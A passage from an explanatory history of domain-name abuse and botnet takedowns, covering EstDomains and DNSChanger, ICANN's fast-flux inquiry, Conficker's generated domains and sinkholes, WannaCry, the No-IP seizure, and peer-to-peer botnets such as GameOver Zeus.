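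In CircleID's *ICANN Terminates EstDomains* (2008), Chris Barton of the antivirus company McAfee thought a registrar would have to be reckless or brazen to consider taking EstDomains' domain names. Hypponen expected the names to be scattered among several registrars. Instead, EstDomains nominated Directi, which had publicly cut ties with it in September, and ICANN approved. The choice was practical because EstDomains already ran on ordering software from the Directi group, as Softpedia reported.

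ICANN announced the move in *281,000 Domains to be Transferred from EstDomains to Directi* on 25 November 2008 and expected the registries to finish it by 1 December. Customers paid nothing for the transfer and kept their existing expiry dates. A change of registrar does not in itself alter a domain's name servers, so a malicious site could stay online throughout. Whether it survived after that depended on how Directi handled complaints, which EstDomains had ignored.

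Nobody seems to have published how many of these names Directi later suspended. Softpedia reported that Directi's work with HostExploit had led to the suspension of 175,547 abusive domains, and that another 527,000 had lost their privacy protection. Those figures predate the transfer, so they don't cover what happened to the names afterwards, but they suggest that Directi was more willing to act than EstDomains. The transfer shows that US prosecutors were wrong when they told a judge, in a 2013 filing quoted by Garris, that after ICANN's decision any domain registered through EstDomains "would not exist on the Internet" for practical purposes.

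The termination stopped EstDomains from selling new gTLD names, but criminals had already started moving to other registrars. After Krebs's column, garwarner saw more criminal domains at Chinese registrars, some of which had subcontractors in Moscow and St Petersburg who let Russian customers appear to be registering in China. He gave no figures. The column cannot explain the whole shift, because three Chinese registrars already held nearly all the surviving fast-flux domains that Konte and colleagues checked in May 2008, four months before the column appeared.

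### Tsastsin and DNSChanger

EstDomains was one of Tsastsin's businesses. Spamhaus' *Targeting Rove Digital* (2011) listed it among the names used by Rove Digital, a group he led. On 19 September 2008, eleven days after Krebs's column, another company acquired Rove Digital. The buyer had the same address in Tartu as Rove Digital, and Garris notes that its main board members were close relatives of Tsastsin.

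The group's most profitable scheme used malware called DNSChanger, which changed an infected computer's settings to send DNS queries to a resolver the group controlled. The resolver could return false answers for names the group chose. Trend Micro, a security company that tracked the group for years, found that the group could redirect about 14,000 domains this way.

*Manhattan U.S. Attorney Charges Seven Individuals for Engineering Sophisticated Internet Fraud Scheme* (2011), from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, describes how the scheme made money. When the user of an infected computer clicked on a search result for the US tax authority, the malware sent them to the site of H&R Block, a tax preparation firm. Advertisers paid the group for such visits, believing they were voluntary. The group also replaced advertisements on real pages, so visitors to the *Wall Street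 Journal* site saw an advertisement for "Fashion Girl LA" where American Express had paid to appear. The malware also blocked antivirus updates. Prosecutors said the group made at least $14 million between 2007 and 2011, from more than four million infected computers in over 100 countries.

Losing a registrar did little to hinder this. The group still needed domain names for the sites that spread the malware, but infected computers reached their rogue resolvers by IP address, so suspending a domain name could not cut them off. The group mainly needed reliable hosting. It lost an important host, Atrivo in San Francisco, in that autumn's wave of hosting shutdowns, but soon moved its main servers to the New York company Pilosoft. Garris calls the losses of 2008 temporary setbacks.

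US investigators began work in earnest in mid-October 2009, and later that month an agent at NASA found 65 of the agency's computers infected. On 8 November 2011 Estonian police arrested Tsastsin and five others, while US authorities seized the rogue resolvers in New York and Chicago. The FBI called the case Operation Ghost Click.

Switching off the resolvers would have left millions of victims unable to reach websites by name. A judge therefore appointed the non-profit Internet Systems Consortium to spend 120 days running replacements that returned correct addresses, and the court later extended this to 9 July 2012. The replacements did not remove the malware, so each victim still had to clean the computer or correct its settings. A month before the deadline, 303,867 unique IP addresses were still querying the replacements.

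Estonia extradited Tsastsin in October 2014, and he pleaded guilty in July 2015 to conspiracy to commit wire fraud and computer intrusion. In April 2016 a judge sentenced him to 87 months in prison and ordered him to forfeit $2.5 million, according to *Estonian Cybercriminal Sentenced For Infecting 4 Million Computers In 100 Countries*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York. He had already served nearly five years. Poltev, whom EstDomains had presented to ICANN as its new head in 2008, received 40 months for the same fraud, which prosecutors said began in 2007.

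## ICANN's fast-flux inquiry and why it produced no ban, 2008 to 2013

When ICANN removed EstDomains over its president's conviction, the accreditation agreement had no rule against fast flux. An ICANN working group had been considering one since June 2008, and in August 2009 it delivered a 154-page report that recommended no new policy.

The idea came from ICANN's Security and Stability Advisory Committee. Its *SSAC Advisory on Fast Flux Hosting and DNS* (2008), known as SAC 025, concluded that cleaning up infected computers would not stop fast flux, because malware such as Storm infected machines faster than anyone could disinfect them. The committee's most specific proposals concerned changing a domain's name servers through a registrar, which double flux requires.

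### What the security committee proposed

In the committee's example, an operator's software replaces the IP addresses of a domain's name servers in the registry's records every three minutes, or up to 480 times a day. A limit on changes per hour, day or week would have forced the operator to use each set of hijacked home computers as name servers for longer. If a registrar allowed one change a day, those computers would have to stay online for a day, giving investigators that long to find them. The committee did not specify a number but wanted a limit that legitimate customers could accept.

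With a minimum TTL of, for example, 30 minutes, the operator could still have replaced a dead name server after three minutes, but resolvers that had stored the old address would have kept trying it for up to half an hour. A ban on scripted changes would have required someone to enter each change by hand. The committee also suggested that registrars check with a domain's listed contact before changing its name servers. This would have prevented an intruder in someone else's account from changing them unnoticed, and an operator with a false identity would have had to keep answering the registrar's queries.

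Another proposal was quarantine, in which the registrar would freeze name-server updates for a suspect domain and log every further attempt, which might lead investigators to whoever made it. The committee also wanted faster suspensions and terms of service that banned illegal use everywhere.

Some registrars were already taking several of these steps. The committee asked ICANN, registries and registrars to turn them into best practices and to consider writing them into future contracts. But the limits on name-server changes could hinder only double flux, since single flux does not involve the registrar.

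### From advisory to working group

ICANN's board accepted the advisory in February 2008 and referred it to the organisation's policy processes, according to ICANN's *SSAC Reports on Domain Name Front Running, Fast Flux, DNSSEC, and WHOIS* (2008). The Generic Names Supporting Organization (GNSO), whose council includes registries, registrars, businesses and non-commercial users, is responsible for policy on generic domain endings. The council asked ICANN's staff for an issues report, and the staff recommended more research before any decision on a formal policy process.

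Council member Mike Rodenbaugh argued against waiting. He wrote in an email, reproduced by Gomes (2008) in *Fast Flux Hosting*, that the research could take place within the process and that the matter was urgent because criminals were launching hundreds of phishing attacks a week. ICANN's General Counsel doubted that much of the subject was within ICANN's mission, but Gross (2008) noted in *Charter for Fast Flux PDP WG* that the support of 30% of the council had been enough to go ahead.

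The first chair, Mike O'Connor, resigned in September 2008 and later blamed the charter, which asked one group to research the problem, design solutions and write policy. He compared this to buying steel for a bridge before anyone had decided to build it or measured the depth of the water. Nineteen people joined the first weekly call, but no call after early April 2009 had more than eight participants.

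### Why the group rejected the technical limits

The proposed minimum TTL fared worst. *Final Report on Fast Flux Hosting* (Konings, 2009) reprints a statement from the gTLD registries saying they could not enforce one. If the .com registry set a TTL of 600 minutes and the domain's own name server set three seconds, resolvers would use the three seconds. A fast-flux operator runs its own name servers and can choose any value. A longer TTL might not have achieved much anyway, since the pharmacy that Konte and colleagues tracked had operated with a TTL nearly a hundred times the committee's suggested minimum.

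A limit on name-server changes was more practical, but the registries pointed out that some double-flux operators changed name servers only every few days or weeks, while legitimate owners sometimes needed more than two or three changes in a month. A limit strict enough to stop the slow operators would have blocked ordinary customers too. A looser limit would still have slowed the fastest networks, as the committee wanted, but the registries doubted that there were enough of them to justify the cost. Konte and colleagues, however, had found double flux to be common, at least in spam.

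The group also considered charging for name-server changes and requiring several contacts to approve each one. It rejected the fee because criminals often paid with stolen cards. It rejected the extra approvals because the fast-flux operator often owned the domain and could supply the contacts.

### A definition that spared Akamai

The charter defined fast flux as rapid and repeated changes to A or NS records that quickly change the IP address to which a domain name resolves. That definition also covers Akamai, and it leaves out criminals who change addresses slowly. Members largely agreed that speed was not essential to fast flux, but they could not agree on which features were essential.

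Christian Curtis, who represented non-commercial users, explained why the narrower definitions failed. One covered only networks on hijacked computers. It would have exempted Akamai, but applying it required an outsider to tell whether a machine's owner had consented, and it would have missed an identical network running on volunteers' computers. Another covered only networks with a criminal purpose, so ICANN or a registrar would have had to decide which country's law applied and whether the customer had broken it. According to Curtis, members judged each definition by the policy it implied, so they could not agree on a definition before they agreed on a policy.

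They also argued about who else needed the technique. Konings lists content delivery companies, organisations that move their sites to escape an attack, and name servers aboard ships or aircraft, whose addresses change as they travel. Most of these need short TTLs or frequent updates, but not thousands of home computers. The closest legitimate parallel was UltraReach, which presented itself as a service for getting round censorship. The non-commercial users saw it as evidence that a ban could expose people who needed to speak anonymously.

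Gary Warner, a computer forensics researcher at the University of Alabama, replied that he had seen no evidence of free-speech groups using fast flux, and that the one example helped people break local law. Some members thought such groups could use other tools, like Tor. Others expected evidence to remain scarce because anyone running such a service had good reason to keep it quiet.

The best answers to the definition problem relied on more than TTLs. Suresh Ramasubramanian observed that legitimate companies do not use hijacked machines or throwaway domains bought with stolen cards. The internet researcher K Claffy thought legitimate and malicious networks could be told apart in practice, though not in theory, because they differed in so many measurable ways. She suggested a list of exempt domains to protect against mistakes.

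The final report's annex applies the score devised by Holz and colleagues, which classifies a site as fast flux if it scores above 142.38. Google's home page returned four addresses in one network and scored 23.82. The pharmacy site feelcomingsecond.com, which sold OxyContin and Valium, scored 139.02. It had seven addresses in seven networks, many of them apparently home broadband connections, and they did not change when the analyst looked again. The formula therefore did not classify the pharmacy as fast flux, even though it was probably the kind of site the group was worried about. The score could avoid flagging large companies, but a ban based on a published threshold would have let operators adjust their networks to score below it.

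IC3's *Fast Flux* (2025), a joint government advisory, calls the technique a national security threat but still notes that legitimate services rotate addresses in the same way.

### Whether ICANN should police use at all

Even a perfect definition of fast flux would not have settled whether ICANN had the authority to act. ICANN could impose a uniform policy only where one was reasonably necessary to keep the DNS and registration services reliable or stable. The registries argued that fast flux harmed users but had not disrupted the DNS or registration services. They did not want ICANN to make them an arm of the police in every country. They also said that hosting firms, registrars and others already dealt with phishing and malware without an ICANN policy. The non-commercial users feared private censorship, because companies that suspend domain names do not have to weigh a speaker's rights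 as a court would.

Bill Woodcock of Packet Clearing House, which ran name servers for nearly sixty top-level domains, challenged the claim about stability in a reply. He said fast flux had pushed registries from daily updates to a constant stream of changes, and that in countries with poor connections the extra traffic could make updates fail and take name servers offline for hours or days. Eric Brunner-Williams, a member from the registrar CORE, thought too few domains were rotating their name servers for the added load to be detectable. The group had not examined Woodcock's data and took no position on his argument.

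The registries also warned that criminals would move to country-code domains, which ICANN's policy would not cover. Two security companies had counted fast-flux domains in 2008. Karmasphere found 52% under China's .cn and 44% under .com, while Arbor found 26% under .cn and 68% under .com. By either count, a rule for gTLDs such as .com would have reached a large share of the domains, though criminals might then have switched to country codes.

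Rock Phish had used many .hk names in 2007, but Hong Kong's registry told the working group that stricter registration checks, with help from the police and the local computer emergency team, had brought the problem under control. Karmasphere found one fast-flux .hk domain in its three months of data, out of about 47,000 domains in all. Tighter rules at a single registry could apparently drive fast flux away from that registry, even if much of it moved elsewhere.

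### Cost, liability and missing data

Registrars would have paid most of the cost of any new checks. Five members from registrars, including GoDaddy and Network Solutions, argued in a joint statement that criminals would soon adapt and that nobody had measured the problem well enough to justify the expense. They were partly right about the data. Karmasphere had found nearly twice as many fast-flux domains in three months as Arbor had in almost nine, because the two companies used different sources and methods. But Moore and Clayton had already shown that fast-flux phishing sites lasted much longer than ordinary ones, and the final report quoted a member who cited their work.

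Brunner-Williams thought abuse followed cheap, automated sales paid for by credit card, and he saw no reason why registrars that avoided this business should pay for the losses of those that pursued it. This was a good argument against spreading the cost over every registrar, but if he was right, the cheap sellers could probably have reduced abuse by changing how they sold names.

The objection about liability was harder to answer, because a registrar that suspended an innocent company's domain might face a lawsuit. The registries doubted that ICANN could protect them from such claims, and they expected some false positives no matter how good detection became. Jon Orbeton of PayPal nevertheless urged ICANN to adopt a faster suspension process that involved certified investigators. An internet provider's employee who dealt with fast-flux domains every day said that slow registrars would not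 improve unless someone forced them to.

Richard Clayton, Moore's co-author, criticised both the draft report and the proposed technical limits. He defined a fast-flux attack as one where defenders had to stop the domain name resolving because removing the host would not work. He therefore argued that ICANN should set out when registrars ought to suspend a name, what standard of conduct to expect from registrars and complaining investigators, and how to compensate innocent owners. eWeek also considered faster suspension the best remedy. Clayton's approach avoided most of the definition problem, since a registrar could suspend a phishing domain without deciding whether it was in flux, but it still required ICANN to accept a role in policing abuse.

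### What came instead

The final report offered the council six ideas for further work. The most important for later policy was to consider whether rules on registration abuse could give registries and registrars the power to suspend fast-flux domains. Some registries, including the one for .info, had already given themselves this power. The group also proposed a public system for reporting fast-flux domains, and a role for ICANN in promoting good practice and checking whether registrars followed it. Some of the security committee's ideas, including limits on automated name-server changes, survived as voluntary advice.

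The motion put to the council in response, recorded in ICANN's *Motions 3 September 2009* (2009), encouraged voluntary best practices and a feasibility study of the reporting system. It referred the question of registrars' powers, including their protection from lawsuits, to a separate working group on registration abuse.

The 2013 Registrar Accreditation Agreement included a clause on abuse, though it did not mention fast flux. It required registrars to publish an address for abuse reports, take reasonable and prompt steps to investigate them, and "respond appropriately". When the police or similar authorities submitted a well-founded report of illegal activity, a staff member with the power to act had to review it within 24 hours.

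A registrar that never read the abuse complaints it received was now in breach of its contract. But the clause did not define an appropriate response or clearly require the registrar to stop the abuse. The 2024 amendments added that requirement. Until then, a registrar could investigate a phishing report, forward it to the customer and argue that it had complied while the domain kept working.

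## Generated domain names and sinkholes, from Conficker onward

A criminal who depends on one domain name benefits from a registrar that is slow to suspend it. By 2008, some botnet operators had avoided this dependence by using malware that computed a new list of domain names every day, so suspending the previous day's name achieved nothing. Code that does this is called a domain generation algorithm (DGA). The best-known early example was in Conficker, a worm (malware that spreads from computer to computer by itself) that appeared in November 2008 and infected millions of Windows machines.

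### How every machine arrives at the same list

A DGA starts from a value that every infected machine can get without contacting the malware's operator. Conficker used the date. Porras, Saidi and Yegneswaran (2009), in *An Analysis of Conficker's Logic and Rendezvous Points*, took the worm's code apart and found that the first version got the date from a popular website such as Google or Yahoo. It fed the date into a random number generator, a formula whose output looks random but is always the same for the same starting value. The output determined the letters of each name and which of five endings, such as .com or .info, it had. All infected machines therefore produced the same 250 names on the same day.

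Each machine looked up the 250 names every three hours. If a name led to a server, the machine tried to download a program from it and install it. The operator could run the same code, register any name on the list and wait for the machines to connect. To prevent this, defenders had to take control of all 250 names, and another 250 the next day.

The algorithm also worked for future dates, so researchers who had extracted it could list next month's names and register them before the operator did. But holding a name did not give them control of the botnet, because Conficker installed only programs that carried its authors' digital signature, which nobody can forge without their secret key. Defenders could shut the operator out and count the machines that connected, but they could not order those machines to delete the worm.

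### From 250 names a day to 50,000

The second version of Conficker, released on 29 December 2008, also generated 250 names a day. It used different starting values and three more top-level domains, so its list never overlapped with the first version's. Defenders therefore had to claim 500 names a day to block both versions, although most accounts mention only 250.

The third version of Conficker appeared in late February 2009. From 1 April it would generate 50,000 domain names a day under more than 100 domain endings, most of them country codes. The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a review that the US Department of Homeland Security commissioned, gives the number of endings as 110 in some places and 116 in others.

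Once a day, each machine tried only 500 of the 50,000 names, and different machines tried different ones. A single registered name would reach 1% of the machines on a given day. Symantec's *W32.Downadup.C Pseudo-Random Domain Name Generation* (2009), which uses another name for the worm, estimated that an operator who registered one name a day could reach a third of the botnet within a month. That is too high, because adding up 1% a day counts some machines more than once. If each machine picks its 500 names afresh every day, its chance of missing the operator's name for 30 days in a row is 0.99³⁰, or 0.74. The operator would reach about 26% of the machines in a month, and half of them after 69 days. Registering 69 names on one day would also reach half.

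The change made each name less useful to the operator. With the earlier versions, the operator could reach every online machine through a single name that defenders missed. Symantec suggested that the worm's author wanted to limit traffic, since few servers could cope with three million machines connecting at once. Machines infected with the third version could also pass programs directly to each other, so reaching 1% of them might be enough to start an update.

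It was much worse for defenders. If they missed one name in 10,000, they would leave one open every 20 days at 500 names a day, and five open every day at 50,000, although the operator would still have to find an open name in time. Registering all 50,000 names each day at a dollar apiece would cost more than $18 million a year.

### What the Conficker Working Group achieved

The security company FireEye had already tried registering generated names in November 2008 to keep the operators of Srizbi, a spam botnet, from controlling it. This worked for about two weeks, but FireEye then ran short of money and the operators regained control.

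The same might have happened with Conficker. *Conficker Summary and Review* (Piscitello, 2010), written for ICANN's security team, describes how one small firm, Support Intelligence, was registering 500 names a day in January 2009, at first with its own money. Neustar, the registry for .biz, warned ICANN that this could not last and asked it to waive its registration fees. ICANN had never had such a request, but it agreed.

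On 3 February, Microsoft, ICANN, security researchers and the registries for the five generic endings met in Atlanta and formed what became the Conficker Working Group. Researchers computed the lists of generated names and sent them to the registries, which blocked the names or pointed them to the group's sinkholes. The group had worried about getting China to cooperate, but the .cn registry agreed quickly. By 12 February, the group had registered all the names for the next ten days. That day, Microsoft announced the partnership and offered $250,000 for information leading to the arrest of the worm's author.

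Some of the generated names already belonged to someone. Southwest Airlines owned one that infected machines were due to contact on 13 March, and traffic from millions of them might have overwhelmed its website. The airline redirected that domain to a sinkhole. Where the working group could not confirm that an existing site was legitimate, the registrar or registry took it down. The Rendon Group found only a few complaints from owners and believed that the working group had promptly restored every site it had closed by mistake, though this assessment relied largely on interviews with 15 of the working group's members.

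On 10 and 17 March, the group also failed to register names it should have blocked, and the operator used them to move machines to the third version. The Rendon Group counts two missed names in one passage and three in another. Nearly a million machines were running the new version by April.

ICANN then had less than three weeks to contact more than 100 country registries. Some wanted a court order first, which was impractical because each name mattered for only one day. One registry accused ICANN of threatening it. The Rendon Group states that the Conficker Working Group blocked every name on 1 April, but this is hard to reconcile with its own finding that a few registries thought local law prevented them from taking part. Piscitello was more cautious and wrote that ICANN's staff had doubted they could get every registry to act in time.

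Nothing happened on 1 April. About a week later the operator installed a program that sold fake antivirus software. Blocking domain names could not have stopped this, because the operator used the direct connections between machines. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) reports that close to a million people bought the software, at $50 to $100 each.

The blocking worked much better against the two older versions, which were on far more machines. Their operator apparently never reached them again after March 2009, and nearly everyone the Rendon Group interviewed called this the Conficker Working Group's main success. The blocking may not have been the only cause, since some members suspected that the publicity had also scared the author off.

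The members were harsher about cleaning up infected machines, which one called an "absolute failure". At least five million were still infected when the Rendon Group finished its interviews. Members thought they should have worked with internet providers from the start and in a more organised way. They also blamed the missed names on a system that needed near-perfect work from volunteers with full-time jobs. Two or three paid staff might have helped. Nobody had decided when the work would end, and several members burned out. Some complained that the US government took information from the group and gave none back.

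### What a sinkhole records and who gets the data

Researchers can register a domain name before the criminal does and point it to a sinkhole. A registrar or registry can also redirect the name there, sometimes under a court order. The sinkhole records the time and the IP address of each connection, along with anything the malware sends. Conficker's first version sent the number of other computers it had infected.

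An IP address shows which network a machine is on, though it does not usually identify a person. Sinkhole operators can therefore send the address and time to the internet provider or company that runs the network, or to a national computer security incident response team (CSIRT), which handles such reports. The provider can look up which customer had the address at that time and contact them. CircleID's *The Story of Conficker and Industry Response* (2009), which reprints Microsoft's account, describes providers using the group's data to find infected computers in this way.

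Sinkhole logs are less reliable for counting infected machines. Conficker's sinkholes recorded 223 million IP addresses in 2009, but estimates of the number of infected machines ranged from about five to fifteen million. Home internet providers keep reassigning addresses, so one computer can appear under several. Asghari and colleagues therefore counted the addresses seen in each hour, which misses computers that are switched off but counts few computers twice.

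Researchers followed the clean-up of Conficker in 62 countries until September 2014. Nearly a million machines were still infected by then, almost six years after Microsoft released the patch. Several countries, including Germany, Japan and Australia, had set up national centres to help providers warn customers and remove malware. The researchers found no visible effect from these centres on how quickly Conficker disappeared. Infections seemed to disappear even more slowly than people replaced their Windows XP computers. This doesn't prove that warnings are useless, because staff at the German centre said much of the country's work on Conficker came before the centre opened. Some providers may also have given Conficker low priority because its operator had lost control of it.

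That reasoning is understandable but risky. A machine left unpatched for years is open to other malware, and Asghari and colleagues found that some networks with Conficker infections also had GameOver Zeus, a botnet that stole banking details. Conficker also made cleaning harder by switching off Windows updates and blocking the websites of antivirus companies. The owner might not notice, because the worm used little of the computer's capacity.

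The sinkholes were still running in 2021. In the talk *Does the DGA work?*, Ziegast (2021), an engineer who helped maintain them, reported about 500 connections a second from the two oldest versions, or 43 million a day. These came from far fewer machines, since a computer that tried all 250 names every three hours could make 2,000 connections a day. Only two of the 110 registries were still cooperating against the third version. Nobody had prepared a list of names beyond 2020, and when Ziegast tried to produce a new one, two programs gave different names for the third version, which left the defenders unsure whether they were registering the right ones. He suspected that the programs rounded numbers differently.

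US authorities have sometimes removed malware themselves. In August 2023 the FBI deleted Qakbot from victims' computers under a court order, according to Shadowserver's *News & Insights*. This avoids waiting for each owner to act, but the authorities need a way to send commands to the malware and a court's permission to change the victims' computers.

### Shadowserver and the Registrar of Last Resort

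The Shadowserver Foundation, a non-profit that set up the Conficker group's first mailing list, now does much of this work permanently. It runs sinkholes for hundreds of botnets, scans the internet for vulnerable machines and sends free daily reports to the owners of affected networks. Shadowserver (2025) reported serving more than 9,000 organisations in March 2025, and Shadowserver (2026) reported more than 10,000 by July 2026, including 201 national CSIRTs covering 175 countries and territories. These figures count the organisations that receive reports, and the Conficker study is a reason not to assume that infected machines are cleaned as a result.

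Shadowserver also operates the Registrar of Last Resort, which holds malicious domain names and does not sell domains to the public. If police seize a name, or researchers want to keep a botnet from using it, someone has to keep it registered and pointed to a sinkhole. A commercial registrar would have to do this, perhaps for years, for a customer who brings in no profit. In its review of 2024, Shadowserver reported that the registrar had helped quarantine millions of domains. Support Intelligence had no such registrar available in January 2009, when it was buying Conficker's names through an ordinary one.

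Police rely heavily on the foundation. Shadowserver's *Media Coverage* lists several operations from autumn 2026 alone. In October, Shadowserver helped Dutch police take down a network that sold access to 178,000 compromised devices. In November, during the international police campaign Operation Endgame, authorities seized 257 domains and 235 servers used by three malware services. Shadowserver worked with providers and CSIRTs to notify the victims.

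Shadowserver depends on donors. Since October 2022 its main source of funding has been the Shadowserver Alliance, whose partners can influence which threats it tackles next. The British government and Google's charitable arm have paid for particular projects. A report on non-profit cybersecurity groups, quoted by Shadowserver, estimated that Shadowserver's services would be worth $830 million to $980 million at market prices and warned that such groups were underfunded. The partners' influence is a possible weakness for an organisation that calls itself neutral, though a sinkhole paid for by one antivirus company would have a more obvious conflict of interest.

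### WannaCry and the value of one unregistered name

On 12 May 2017, ransomware called WannaCry began spreading through a flaw in Windows. It locked files on more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and forced hospitals in England to cancel appointments. Before doing any damage on a new machine, the program tried to contact one long, meaningless domain name, and it stopped if a server answered.

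Nobody had registered the name until Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher, noticed it that afternoon and bought it for about $11. He routinely registered such names to track botnets and did not know that this one would halt the attack. Once the name led to his sinkhole, new copies of WannaCry that could reach it stopped before encrypting anything. The check may have been a crude way to detect researchers' equipment. Some analysis systems answer every lookup, so a reply from an unregistered name would have been a sign that someone was examining the program.

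Registering the name did not unlock files that WannaCry had already encrypted, or protect computers that could not reach it, such as those in organisations whose filters blocked it as malicious. Hutchins had to keep only this one name online, rather than deal with thousands every day as Conficker's defenders did. But the worm was still present on many networks and would have resumed if the server had stopped answering. Attackers soon tried to knock the server offline with botnets built from the Mirai malware.

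In October 2026, the Dutch firm Eye Security noticed a client's laptop trying to reach an expired domain used by the updater of Time4Popcorn, an abandoned program. Anyone who bought the domain could have installed software on the machines that still contacted it. Eye Security registered it, found millions of vulnerable devices and later handed control to Shadowserver.

### 3322.org, No-IP and the legitimate users next door

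Hutchins's domain had no other users. Microsoft faced a harder case with dynamic DNS services, which give each customer a name under a shared domain and update that name's IP address whenever the customer's home connection gets a new one. Criminals use these services to control malware, but other customers use them to reach a security camera or a small server at home, and a court order against the shared domain affects them all.

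In September 2012 a federal court in Virginia let Microsoft take control of 3322.org, a Chinese service of this kind. Microsoft was pursuing Nitol, malware its investigators had found on new computers bought in China. It blocked about 70,000 subdomains it considered malicious and kept answering lookups for the rest. Within about three weeks it settled with the owner, who got the domain back and agreed to direct malicious subdomains to a sinkhole run by China's national response team.

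Microsoft tried the same approach in June 2014 against No-IP, a widely used American service. A federal court in Nevada approved the seizure of more than 20 of No-IP's domains without first hearing from No-IP. Microsoft had identified about 18,000 malicious subdomains and again planned to let the other traffic through, but its name servers could not handle the load. No-IP said about four million names stopped working, more than 200 for each malicious name on Microsoft's list. Microsoft blamed a technical error, returned the domains within days and accepted in a settlement that No-IP had not knowingly supported malware. No-IP said it would have removed the malicious names itself if Microsoft had asked.

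Filtering spares legitimate users only if the new operator can handle all the traffic. Defenders of such seizures can cite 3322.org as a case where it worked, but the people who lose service if it fails have no say in the decision. Asking for the 18,000 names to be suspended would have carried much less risk, because the service already responded to complaints. Secrecy is easier to justify when the provider is helping the criminals, because a warning would give them time to move.

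Sinkholes also raise a privacy problem. Their logs amount to a list of vulnerable computers, which would be valuable to other criminals. Some members of the Conficker group also worried about companies that registered names to collect this data and then sold clean-up services to the victims. In response, the group kept the logs at Georgia Tech, which it regarded as neutral, under agreements that limited who could use them. Blocking the names without a sinkhole would avoid collecting this data, but then nobody could notify the victims. The case for keeping the logs is therefore strongest when the operator uses them to notify victims, and weaker when they are only stored or used to attract customers.

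The objection to private enforcement is that companies and volunteers were deciding which websites could stay online. The Rendon Group acknowledged that people might question the Conficker group's authority to take down domains without regulatory oversight, but considered the takedowns essential to containing the botnet. Conficker generated a new list of domains every day, so a court order for each list would have come too late. ICANN later created an expedited process that lets a gTLD registry request a contract waiver during a security emergency. The waiver protects the registry from a dispute with ICANN, but the process gives the owner of a wrongly blocked site no new way to appeal.

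A judge's approval did not protect No-IP's customers either, because the court heard only Microsoft's side. Microsoft still uses such court orders. In March 2026, it worked with Europol to seize 330 domains that ran Tycoon 2FA, a service that rented out phishing tools. Because those domains belonged to the phishing service itself, the seizure put far fewer legitimate users at risk than taking over a dynamic DNS provider.

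## Peer-to-peer botnets and other ways around the DNS

Conficker used direct connections between infected machines only as a second channel, but other criminals built botnets that relied mainly on such connections. In a peer-to-peer botnet, infected machines pass orders and updates to one another, so the operator needs no domain name that a registrar could suspend and no single server whose loss would end the botnet.

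### How infected machines find one another

Each machine keeps a peer list of the IP addresses of some other infected machines. It contacts these peers regularly, drops those that have stopped answering and requests more addresses from the rest. If a peer has a newer order or a newer version of the malware, the machine copies it, and its other peers then copy it from that machine. The operator can therefore give an order to a few machines and wait for it to spread. A newly infected machine has no peers yet, so the malware includes a starting list.

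Researchers can take the malware apart, learn its protocol and join the network with their own machine. As with Conficker, digital signatures can stop them from issuing commands. Storm lacked this protection, and in 2008 researchers showed that anyone could make its machines run any program. By late 2012, all active peer-to-peer botnets signed their commands.

The operator of a peer-to-peer botnet can stop researchers from forging orders but cannot protect the peer lists in the same way, as Rossow, Andriesse and colleagues explain in *SoK* (2013). Infected machines have to keep exchanging the addresses of machines that are online, and checking every machine's identity would require a central authority, which a peer-to-peer network does not have. Researchers can therefore hand out false addresses.

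The researchers describe a botnet as a directed graph, with an arrow from machine A to machine B if B is on A's list. To take it over, defenders replace entries until every machine's list contains at least one sinkhole and no other reachable machine. Orders then cannot pass from one infected machine to another. Cutting the arrows without adding sinkholes would also stop the orders, but defenders would have no log of infected machines.

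Most infected machines are behind a home router or company firewall, so they can contact others but nobody can contact them first, which makes a botnet hard to count. In November 2012 Rossow and colleagues ran a crawler, a program that kept requesting peer lists, on the banking botnet GameOver Zeus. In 24 hours it found 63,976 addresses, of which only 8,306 answered. They also planted a fake peer, which infected machines contacted from 193,495 addresses. Some machines changed address during the day, but the malware gave each one a permanent ID, and the number of different IDs levelled off near 140,000. The whole network therefore depended on the small minority of machines that others could reach.

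Peer-to-peer botnets varied widely in design. ZeroAccess machines accepted peer lists they had not requested, so inserting false entries was almost trivial. Sality machines scored each neighbour's behaviour and would not replace one with a good score, and the researchers judged that botnet extremely resilient. Defenders had already taken over two versions of Kelihos, a spam botnet, but a third soon appeared. A Kelihos machine that lost all its peers looked up a domain name hosted on a fast-flux network, so a registrar could still have interfered with its recovery.

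### GameOver Zeus and its fallback

GameOver Zeus appeared in September 2011. Earlier versions of Zeus, which also stole banking passwords, took orders from central servers that researchers regularly tracked and attacked. The new version changed what victims saw when they visited their bank's real website. It might capture a one-time login code and show a maintenance notice while the thieves used the code. According to Krebs on Security (2014), the gang had about 1,500 such scripts, aimed at more than 700 financial institutions, none of them in Russia. Single thefts ranged from $10,000 to $6.9 million.

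The last figures come from *Gameover Zeus* (Sandee, Werner and Peterson, 2015), a talk by two researchers and the FBI agent who led the investigation. The talk describes a network with several layers. Ordinary peers passed around a new configuration file every day and a new version of the malware every week. The operators chose some of the machines as proxy nodes, which carried stolen data towards the gang and commands back to the victims. More relays sat between the proxy nodes and the gang's servers, which the gang rented at high prices from a bulletproof hosting company.

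A machine that received no update for seven days first tried a set of built-in IP addresses. If none worked, it used a DGA that produced 1,000 domain names a week under .com, .net, .org, .biz, .info and .ru. One of the people who later took over the botnet told Krebs on Security that the operators had registered a few of these names to reach a version that a bug had stopped from updating through its peers.

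The malware also had defences against false peers. An infected machine blocked any address that contacted it too often. *Highly Resilient Peer-to-Peer Botnets Are Here* (Andriesse et al., 2013) found that the malware accepted only one peer from each block of 4,096 neighbouring addresses, so defenders could not fill its peer list with sinkholes from one data centre.

Earlier attacks on the botnet had failed. In the first, researchers poisoned the peer lists but did not know about the proxy nodes, and infected machines kept communicating with the gang through those nodes. The gang studied each attack and then strengthened the malware. Rossow and colleagues concluded from their own tests that defenders could succeed only temporarily as long as the fallback channels worked, and that a lasting takeover would need several domain registries to cooperate.

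### Operation Tovar

The FBI's Pittsburgh office began working on the botnet in June 2012, after thieves used it against a small local business. By the end of the year, the agents and about ten technical experts had decided to attack the network as well as pursue its owners. Motherboard's *How the FBI Took Down the Botnet Designed to Be ‘Impossible’* describes more than a year of preparation, much of it in weekly conference calls. The investigators wanted to act against every channel at once, because the gang could use any channel left open to repair the others and might destroy evidence once it noticed the operation.

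On 7 May 2014 Ukrainian police seized and copied command servers in Kyiv and Donetsk, according to Lincoln Daily News. On 28 May a federal judge in Pittsburgh granted a restraining order, which stayed sealed until the operation was under way. The takeover began on 30 May.

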